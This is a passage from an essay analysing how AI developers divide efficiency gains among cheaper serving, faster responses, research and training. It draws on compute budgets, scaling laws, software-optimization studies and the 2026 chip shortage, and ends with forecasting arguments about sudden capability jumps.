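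Removing 30% of the prompt tokens also cut the pass rate from 26% to 1.5%. However, 26% is low for these models on standard tests, and 21 tokens is very short for a program or a worked calculation, so the set-up may have been faulty. Johnson also estimated the energy use instead of measuring it. The experiment is stronger evidence that savings can be offset than of how often this happens.

### The price of speed

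A provider can also use an efficiency gain to respond faster. Chips are cheapest to run when they serve many requests together, but the provider can speed up each response by serving fewer requests at a time or spreading the model over more chips. Spreading the model gives each chip less to fetch and calculate, but the chips must exchange results several times in every layer. Beyond a certain number of chips, the delays from these exchanges outweigh the time saved.

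Erdil estimates that an efficient arrangement for DeepSeek-V3 would use 54 H100 chips to serve 247 requests at once. Each user would receive 116 tokens a second, at a cost of $1.10 per million tokens. The highest possible speed is 215 tokens a second, with 14 chips serving a single request. Those chips cost $28 an hour and produce 774,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $36, which is 33 times as much as in the efficient arrangement for less than twice the speed.

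Customers seem to value speed highly. To match the speeds and prices that providers offered, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so that a customer would pay about eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast.

Under that assumption, providers may take an efficiency gain entirely as speed. Erdil's example is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens. For the open model Llama 3.1 405B, the technique moves the best arrangement from 35 tokens a second at $6.54 per million tokens to 71 tokens a second at $7.33. The provider could have used it to make tokens cheaper, but makes more money by serving 26 requests at a time instead of 80.

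Whether the extra speed is worth its price depends on who is waiting. Sun and colleagues valued a user's time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6-terra on the terminal tasks, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared. At that wage, receiving a 10,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 at 215 tokens a second instead of 116 saves 40 seconds, worth 37 cents. The faster tokens cost 33 times as much, but that adds only 35 cents, so the speed is roughly worth the price if the user has nothing else to do while waiting. When an agent works overnight, the extra 35 cents saves none of the user's time.

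## Developers' compute budgets: serving, research and training

Serving customers takes less than half of the computing budget at the AI developers with published or reported accounts. Most of the rest goes into research and training, so data on prices and usage leave out much of what developers do with efficiency gains. When a better method makes training cheaper, a developer can train a model as good as its last one for less, or spend the same amount on a stronger one. It can also train a smaller model for longer, which saves computing power on every later request.

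### A smaller model, trained for longer

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. Serving takes about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. If a model has N parameters, trains on D tokens and later processes T tokens for customers, then

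lifetime operations = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

A small model can match a larger one by training on more text. Scaling laws, which predict a model's error from N and D, give a rough idea of how much more. Epoch AI's researchers fitted this one in 2024 to the results of DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments:

error = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085 ÷ D^0.3658

The three models below have the same predicted error, and each processes 100 trillion tokens for customers. The last three columns are in units of 10^24 operations.

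| Parameters | Training tokens | Training | Serving | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 billion | 4 trillion | 4.8 | 40 | 44.8 |
| 100 billion | 10.7 trillion | 6.4 | 20 | 26.4 |
| 50 billion | 94 trillion | 28.1 | 10 | 38.1 |

The 100-billion-parameter model takes a third more compute to train than the largest one but uses 41% less over its lifetime. It makes up for the extra training compute once it has served about 8 trillion tokens, which would take just over a week with 1% of Google's traffic in spring 2026. Halving the size again isn't worthwhile, because the smallest model needs 23 times as much training text as the largest, and a developer might struggle to find that much good text.

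The calculation ignores long prompts and any training after the model has learned to predict text. But it shows why a developer with many customers would use part of a gain in training efficiency to shrink its models, and why one with few customers might not.

A developer can also take an efficiency gain in several forms at once. An essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same computing power to train, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. It also uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, so serving a token takes about a fiftieth of the arithmetic.

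### How fast training gets cheaper

Published estimates of the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given capability range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues, who put benchmarks on a common scale, estimated about sixfold. In the same month, Aaron Scher estimated that the computing power needed to catch up with an earlier model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The guess in Epoch AI's essay is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2- and 50-fold.

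Scher chooses a level of capability and tracks the smallest training run that reaches it. The essay's main objection is that each trend line passes through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change the slope greatly. Some published lines imply that the computing power needed falls 30,000-fold a year. The sample is also limited largely to open models, because leading developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used. Some small open models learned from the outputs of stronger ones. Researchers can try to exclude these, but developers don't always disclose where their training data came from.

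The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to computing power and time. Such models often assume that every developer is equally efficient at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make one such estimate up to nine times too high. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave some reason to doubt the assumption when he said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

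Neither approach fully captures gains from reinforcement learning, because developers have published too little about how much compute they use for it. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. A rate of several-fold a year seems well supported, but the evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish threefold from tenfold.

### Catching up and moving ahead

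Part of the gap between sixfold and 60-fold comes from measuring different things. Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, and a year later a rival matches it with 3 × 10^24. Catching up then takes about 33 times less compute. If the leader uses 10^26 operations again, its new model may be only as good as one that would have taken 6 × 10^26 with the old methods, a sixfold efficiency gain at the frontier.

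The rival already knows that the result is possible, and it can also train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training computation. A leader has no stronger model to learn from unless it trains a larger one itself, in which case it pays to train both.

Catch-up efficiency determines how soon other companies can reach last year's level. A jump in the best models depends on frontier efficiency, so Scher's higher figure is weaker evidence about such a jump than it might seem.

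Better data may explain much of the progress in both cases. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Beren Millidge attributes most of the progress to data, an argument described as partly convincing in Epoch AI's essay. Developers used to train on almost unfiltered web pages. They now filter the text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and have models write examples for the tasks they care about. Followers can use stronger models to produce such data, while leaders can generate many solutions and keep the ones that pass a check.

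OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, so part of what they save on training operations goes to data suppliers. Writing and checking synthetic examples also uses computing power, which a count of the training run's operations may leave out.

The essay also considers whether some methods help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study it relies on, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from two changes in method. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the largest figures are very uncertain.

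If the pattern holds, a developer gets the full benefit of such a method only by training on a large scale, not by running the same experiment on fewer chips. This would favor using efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to save computing power. However, in the year before the essay appeared, capabilities kept improving without much growth in training computation. According to the essay, better data explains this more easily.

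### Where the computing budget goes

Epoch AI has compiled spending figures for three developers. The figures for Anthropic are estimates based on press reports, while two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published theirs when they went public.

| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving | Share for research and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (estimate) | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
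| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and earned $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the computing went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to an estimate reported in Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

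These figures suggest that Anthropic's serving costs fell sharply relative to its revenue. It spent an estimated 60 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in 2025, and less than 19 cents in the first half of 2026 (a third of $8.945 billion, divided by $16.286 billion). The comparison is rough, because the 2025 figure comes from a reported profit margin that may include other costs, and customers may have paid more for better models. But Anthropic evidently kept some of its serving gains as a larger margin on each sale, rather than passing them all on as lower prices, and it spent heavily on research.

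Anthropic also seems to have had no chips to spare, since it rented more at a premium. Its computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was larger than for the previous six months combined, according to the research firm Sacra. The bill came to 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, and Anthropic blamed the increase mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year by May.

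The evidence for OpenAI is less direct. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Epoch AI used the electrical power of OpenAI's data centers to estimate that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including $5 billion for research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models.

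### Experiments and final training runs

Simple arithmetic also suggests that final training runs take up a small part of Anthropic's budget. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed and a rent of $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. Research took more than half of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026, so such a run would cost at most about 3% of what the company spent on research computing in that period. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more H100s at the end of 2025, enough to finish the run in about three days.

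Much of the remainder goes to experiments. Researchers test a new method on small models, check that it still works on larger ones, and abandon most of what they try. They also use compute to generate data, train models that the company never releases, and run AI agents that help with the research. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research compute and safety work used about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

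A failed experiment isn't necessarily overhead, because the researchers often have no cheaper way to learn that an idea doesn't work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

With labor unchanged, four times as much research compute makes progress 1.9 times as fast. Better training methods have a similar effect, since each experiment needs less compute and researchers can run more of them. Developers therefore put part of an efficiency gain into looking for the next one. If labor also doubles, whether through hiring or AI assistance, progress is 2.7 times as fast, so AI that speeds up researchers also makes extra chips more valuable.

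Tadepalli uses this to question an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. When he counts the growth in research computing separately, he puts the share below half. The exponents are assumptions, but he argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation.

The accounts don't show how much of the research computing is idle. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish a breakdown of their computing use, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. In their invented example, 66% of computing power goes to improving capabilities, including 2% that serves customers and also feeds into training. Another 19% only serves customers, and 7% is idle as spare machines, broken machines and new racks not yet in use. A real breakdown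 of this kind would be better evidence about idle hardware than anything developers now publish, though it wouldn't show which experiments were worth running.

### Better models from smaller training runs

Two recent cases show that many training runs did not keep growing with developers' budgets. The runs would have kept growing if developers had taken their efficiency gains only as higher capability.

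OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was an unusually large model. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5, released that August, probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model improved results more than further enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At launch, GPT-5 also cost customers a fifteenth as much per output token as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably take more computing power to train than GPT-5.

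Data on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, show why OpenAI could do this. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

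GPT-4.5 predicted text best, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, so the 15.5-point difference in their index scores must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

These comparisons overstate the saving because reasoning models write much longer answers, which moved part of the compute from training to serving. Reasoning models also generate many trial answers during reinforcement learning. Both are reasons to prefer a small model, which uses less compute per token.

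The figures come from a debate about whether developers should use loss to slow the development of AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to one from OpenAI and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many took considerably fewer, and the count includes reinforcement learning.

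Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023. The largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If they had kept growing even fourfold a year, they would have passed 10^27 operations by March 2026, over ten times the training compute of most 2026 Claude models. McCandlish says some of those Claude models still advanced the frontier of capability, and attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

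Anthropic had a commercial reason to look efficient in December 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares. But McCandlish asked governments to regulate developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's AI law, and said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other companies. The disclosure seems credible, though it may make Anthropic look more efficient than it is if the count leaves out the computing power spent on synthetic data or on larger models used to train smaller ones.

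AI capabilities kept improving at least as fast despite the smaller training runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025. Developers therefore used efficiency gains to keep individual training runs fairly small while buying more chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

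### The largest models of 2026

Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so some could have been much larger. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from hardware and prices, guessed in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train. He considers about 3 × 10^26 possible for Fable 5.0. That would be at least three times the size of most Claude training runs that year, but a quarter of what the earlier trend would have given.

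Nesov also lowered his guess for the Opus 4 models, which rank below Fable, from about 650 billion parameters used for each token to 450 billion. A smaller model should be cheaper to serve, so to match Anthropic's prices and profit margins, he had to assume that the company's chips deliver only about 40% of their peak performance when serving, down from his earlier assumption of 60–70%. If he is right, Anthropic's serving hardware has more unused capacity than outsiders believed, even while it is busy. But his guess depends on several others, and a somewhat higher profit margin would explain the same prices.

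The larger models cost customers more. In simulated workdays run by Barres and colleagues, Fable 5.2 cost about three times as much per run as Opus 5.5 at the same effort setting. But Fable at its lowest effort did about as well as Opus at its highest, for less than half the price, because it needed less reasoning. A small model is cheapest for tasks it can do quickly, but if it needs a long chain of reasoning, the extra tokens can cancel out its lower price per token.

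Efficiency gains therefore went to both cheaper serving and higher capability, in proportions that differ between models. The falling price of older capabilities and the small size of most training runs suggest that some of the gains made serving cheaper. Some also went to capability, judging by the rapid progress of the best models and the larger models at the top of Anthropic's range. Leading developers seem to have prioritized capability, since they put more computing power into research than into serving and kept increasing both.

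Nesov's guesses about the next generation follow the same pattern. He thinks training methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given model about threefold, so Anthropic could now match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 operations. But he expects its next large model, whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27. That is five times his figure for Fable 5.0, equivalent to a fifteenfold increase with the old methods.

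## Recovery tests: how much computing power could be freed, and how fast

Overhead that developers can remove is a reserve of computing power, so whether the absorption hypothesis holds depends on how much they could remove and how quickly. One way to measure this is to keep the hardware fixed, improve the software and see how much faster the software runs.

### Better software on the same machine

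For a single task, the gain can be very large. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) wrote a Python program that multiplies two large matrices, then rewrote it in stages for the same computer. Switching to Java made it about ten times faster. The final version, in carefully tuned C, was more than 50,000 times faster than the Python version, taking about 0.4 seconds instead of several hours. It divided the work among all the processor's cores, kept data close to the core that needed it, and used instructions that do several multiplications at once. It ran at about 40% of the processor's peak speed, so it could become at most 2.5 times faster on that computer.

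AI developers cannot expect a gain like this, because they don't multiply matrices in plain Python. A ready-made Intel library does the same multiplication about as fast as the tuned program, and AI software has relied on such libraries for years.

Waste is harder to remove when it is spread through a large program. In a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, three members of the team describe how programmers save time by adapting existing code to a job it does not quite fit, such as using a full speech recognizer to tell "yes" from "no". If each shortcut is 80% efficient, a program with 20 layers of them is about 1% efficient (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01). Recovering the other 99% could mean rewriting every layer, and a company may not know whether the work was worthwhile until it has paid for it. *There’s Plenty of Room at the Top* calls such gains "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

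Chess shows that better methods can get much more out of old hardware. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates that a modern program, Stockfish 8, could play at Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. That is a 100- to 1,000-fold gain, or about ten years of hardware progress. A follow-up by the same author, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts Stockfish's rating on an ordinary 1997 computer at about 3,000, roughly 150 points above Kasparov's.

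The experiment limited how many positions Stockfish could examine and converted that limit into the speed of older machines, rather than running the program on a real 486. It also left Stockfish a modern amount of memory. Newer methods may transfer less well to old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and some old machines could not run its larger networks.

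In hindsight, chess had a large hardware overhang in 1994. But nobody knew how to write Stockfish then, and programmers took about two decades to work it out. Deep Blue's extra computation was not overhead in 1997, because no known method could play as well with less.

### Why a faster part barely speeds up the whole

A program contains many steps, and speeding up one of them leaves the others as slow as before. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when a step that takes a fraction f of the running time becomes s times faster:

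overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If matrix multiplication takes half of a program's running time, making it 50,000 times faster only doubles the speed of the program.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which Gemini models write programs, automatic tests score them, and the models try to improve on the best ones. The agent made an important matrix operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that operation had taken about 5% of the training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved only about 5%.

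Speculative decoding has the same limit. Epoch AI estimates that drafting tokens with a small model makes writing an answer about three times as fast, but it doesn't speed up reading the prompt. The chips' total output therefore rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. That is still a large gain, but most big providers probably use the technique already, so they can't gain it again.

### Savings on AI chips

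Epoch AI's comparison with real test runs gives a rough upper limit on the speedup still available from better serving software. The software reached about 65% of the chips' peak speed for arithmetic and 30% of their peak speed for fetching data from memory. Perfect software for the same calculations would therefore be about 1.5 times as fast when arithmetic is the bottleneck and 3.3 times as fast when memory is. The achievable speedup is smaller, because no software reaches the peak and the 30% figure includes time that chips spend exchanging data. A new algorithm that needed fewer calculations could exceed these limits.

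Services that offer many different models waste more computing power. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Alibaba's cloud service devoted 17.7% of its 30,000 chips to rarely used models that received only 1.35% of requests, leaving those chips idle most of the time.

Sharing chips between models is harder than it sounds, because a model takes a long time to answer. If requests for a model arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each takes a time T to serve, the chance that the model is in use at any moment is

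1 − e^(−λT)

At Alibaba, a rarely used model received a request about every 27 seconds and took 17 seconds to answer it, so nearly half of these models were in use at any moment. A system that switches models only between requests can therefore put only about two of them on each chip. Aegaeon switches partway through an answer, writing a few tokens with one model and then a few with another, so one chip can serve up to seven models.

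In a trial with 47 models, this reduced the number of chips from 1,192 to 213 and raised the average share of their capacity in use from 13–34% to 48%. Over 70 hours, Xiang and colleagues observed no interruptions or missed speed targets. The trial freed 979 chips, which was 82% of those previously used for these models and about 3% of the 30,000. If the system worked equally well for all the rarely used models, it would free about 15% of the 30,000. Even then, many chips would be partly idle, because Alibaba keeps spare capacity for busy periods and breakdowns.

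AlphaEvolve has made smaller savings across a much larger system. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. The table compares the gain from each change with its effect on the whole system.

| Change | Gain where it applies | Effect on the whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster matrix operation (Google) | 23% faster | 1% less training time for Gemini |
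| Better job scheduling (Google) | 0.7% of computing power recovered | The same, since it applies company-wide |
| Pooling rarely used models (Alibaba) | 82% fewer chips | About 3% of chips freed |
| Speculative decoding (Epoch AI's estimate) | Writing about 3 times as fast | 38–50% less serving time |

AI agents may shorten the search for such savings. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to tune a low-level routine from weeks to days. In two days, it also found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2026).

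Outside companies made larger gains with the same tool. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the scientific software company Schrödinger made one type of model train and run about four times as fast. This would make sense if Google had already removed most of the easy waste from its own systems. But Google DeepMind chose these examples to promote AlphaEvolve, so typical gains are probably smaller.

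### DeepSeek and the case for a huge reserve

Trask gives a much larger estimate in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*. Trask reasons that if a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, 90% of what the old one used was waste. Trask guesses that models could eventually use a far smaller part of their network for each token, saving 4,000-fold to 39-million-fold, and that the networks could also be 10 to 40 times smaller. With the savings from ending most retraining included, Trask's total is between 140,000-fold and 5.5-billion-fold. Trask argues that because the waste is in software, updates could remove it almost instantly.

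These figures rest largely on an analogy with how many books a librarian has to open to answer a question, and nobody has built a model that comes close to them. They are guesses about what researchers may discover, like a 1994 estimate of how well a desktop computer might one day play chess. Until someone finds a more efficient method, developers have no overhead of this kind to remove.

Trask's main example is DeepSeek, which had a strong reason to economize because US export controls kept Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have slower connections between chips. Its engineers wrote low-level code that let the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. They also used a mixture-of-experts design, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. That is about one-eighteenth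 of the total, but the real saving is less than 18-fold because a model that used all its parameters could match V3 with fewer than 671 billion.

V3 also stores a compressed record of the text it has processed. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed to relate each new token to earlier ones, but it greatly reduces the data the chips must fetch. The tradeoff is usually worthwhile because the chips often have spare arithmetic capacity while generating text.

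DeepSeek's savings were real, but a rival could not get most of them by updating its software. A company whose model used all its parameters for every token had to train a new model to adopt the sparser design, known as mixture of experts. Other developers had already used that design, so the idea did not come from the export controls. The controls' effect is easier to see in the code DeepSeek wrote to cope with slow connections. Alibaba faced the same controls and ran its pooling trial on H20s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

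Leading developers were short of chips by the spring of 2026, even though DeepSeek had published its methods. If most of the demand for chips came from waste that an update could remove, demand should have fallen after that publication.

### What developers did in the 2026 shortage

The shortage gave developers a good reason to remove any overhead they could find. If they had a large reserve of computing power that was easy to recover, they should have been able to keep serving everyone.

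Anthropic found efficiency savings, but not enough to avoid tightening the limits on how much subscribers could use its Claude models during busy weekday hours in March 2026. The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026) reports that the company expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. "We've landed a lot of efficiency wins to offset this," wrote Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar, as quoted in Claw Times. He advised customers to run large background jobs at quieter times, so Anthropic evidently had some spare capacity at those times. Anthropic removed the peak-hour limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, when it rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

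OpenAI closed its video-generation app Sora, which had been using a lot of computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products that were expensive to run. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026), the journalist Reed Albergotti reports that other developers told him they feared they had bought too little computing power.

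Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not meet demand, and Meta told its employees to save tokens, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). To save money, Meta, Uber and AT&T had already capped their employees' use of AI, and Amazon had dropped a leaderboard that ranked employees by usage, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Such a leaderboard encourages people to use tokens whether or not they need them, so some of this usage was probably easy to give up. Amazon also pressed its engineers to stop wasting CPU capacity, which AI agents also need, according to *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* (Tom's Hardware).

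These responses suggest that the leading developers could not quickly recover enough overhead to meet demand, but they don't show that little overhead remained. A company can impose a usage limit in a day, while writing and testing new serving software takes longer, so rationing would come first even if large savings were possible later.

Cutting tokens quickly can also reduce quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its coding agent in March and April 2026. Anthropic made them mainly to give users faster or shorter responses, not because it was short of chips, but a developer might make similar changes in a shortage.

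On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after about five weeks. On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug that took Anthropic 15 days to fix made the agent delete its reasoning again at every later turn, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also used up customers' quotas faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in temporary storage.

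The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in the final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Even when a developer can cut tokens quickly, it may need weeks to learn whether they were overhead.

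### Getting more from existing models

Developers can also get better results from a finished model without making it cheaper to run. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and choosing the best of several answers. They measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques improved results as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Where a technique required further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original.

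The gains came from different benchmarks, so one can't multiply them to estimate a total reserve. Many current products also include these techniques already. A coding agent, for example, has tools, a scaffold and long reasoning at release, so much of the overhang that Davidson and colleagues found is now in use.

AlphaEvolve is a more recent example of what a scaffold can add. Google DeepMind used it with existing Gemini models on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than the previous best method for that case, from 1969. Gemini evidently had abilities that ordinary chat did not bring out. But AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score the answers, and its many attempts use a lot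 of computing power.

Extra reasoning also takes more computing power. At its highest effort, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 more than doubled its success rate in Barres and colleagues' workday tests, but each run cost nearly eight times as much. If computing power rises in proportion to cost, a developer with a fixed number of chips could run only about an eighth as many of these tasks. The developer would therefore need spare hardware to use the ability widely, though the ability itself may appear overnight.

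Some abilities still require a new model. When Anthropic tested whether its models could have caught the bug in Claude Code, Opus 4.7 found it when given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Moving chips from customers to research

A developer can free far more computing power by giving up useful work than by removing overhead. If research and training use a share r of its chips, stopping everything else multiplies their computing power by at most

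1 ÷ r

A developer that uses 10% of its chips for research can increase its research computing power at most tenfold by moving all its chips to research. Anthropic used an estimated 60% of its computing power for research and training in 2025, so it could have gained at most 1.7-fold. For the Chinese developer Z.ai, which used 95%, the limit was about 1.05-fold.

More efficient serving frees less than this. If a developer with 60% of its chips in research and 40% in serving doubled its serving efficiency, it could move 20% of its chips to research, which would increase research computing by a third. In Tadepalli's model, progress depends on research computing raised to the power 0.45, so this increase would make software progress about 14% faster if the number of researchers stayed the same. If the developer stopped serving customers altogether and moved all its chips to research, progress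 would be about 26% faster. Even a tenfold increase in research computing would make progress only 2.8 times as fast.

A single training run could grow much more, because most research computing is used for other things. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 would pay for a run of about 6.4 × 10^27 operations, more than 60 times what most of that year's Claude models took to train. But that run would occupy all of the company's machines for six months, leaving none for customers or for the experiments researchers use to learn how to train such a large model.

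Lost revenue is probably the greatest obstacle to such a move. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was almost twice its computing bill. If it stopped serving customers, its investors would have to pay for the chips. Contracts may also oblige a developer to keep serving customers, though Google's limits on Meta show that even a very large customer can lose some access.

Network design also affects how easily a developer can repurpose serving chips. Training one large model requires fast connections among thousands of chips because they must constantly exchange results. Chips that serve customers can work in smaller groups, such as the 72-chip racks in Epoch AI's model of serving. A developer can't easily combine racks in distant data centers for one training run, but it can use them to run small experiments or to generate synthetic data and the trial answers that reinforcement learning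 requires. The more a developer relies on this kind of work, the more easily it can use serving chips.

A developer can also rent chips. When Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 agreement, it expected to have access to the new capacity within a month. If those chips are about as fast as H100s, they amount to at most a fifth of the computing power Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Renting chips didn't require Anthropic to turn any customers away, unlike moving its own chips out of serving.

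## Forecasting arguments: what absorption implies for sudden jumps

More efficient software, redirected chips and rented data centers could each give a developer more computing power at short notice. Forecasters who expect a *sudden jump*, a rise in AI capability or impact much faster than the preceding trend, usually expect a larger change than these would bring. Some expect huge numbers of copies of a new model to be working as soon as it exists. Others expect progress to leap forward when a pause ends, AI to improve its own software, or someone to find a use for abilities that existing models already have. Some of these arguments don't depend on today's chips being idle.

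### Many copies at once

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that human-level AI might arrive when hardware was already plentiful. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had made a similar argument in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). The paper's premises are that software may be the last missing piece, that copying a finished program costs almost nothing, and that each copy can do a skilled person's work. If these premises hold, the first human-level AI very soon becomes a large workforce.

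Today, the chips that train a model could also run the copies. Training on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations for a model with N parameters, and serving takes 2 × N per token. If training lasted t seconds and each copy processes s tokens a second, the same chips could run

copies = (6 × N × D ÷ t) ÷ (2 × N × s) = 3 × D ÷ (s × t)

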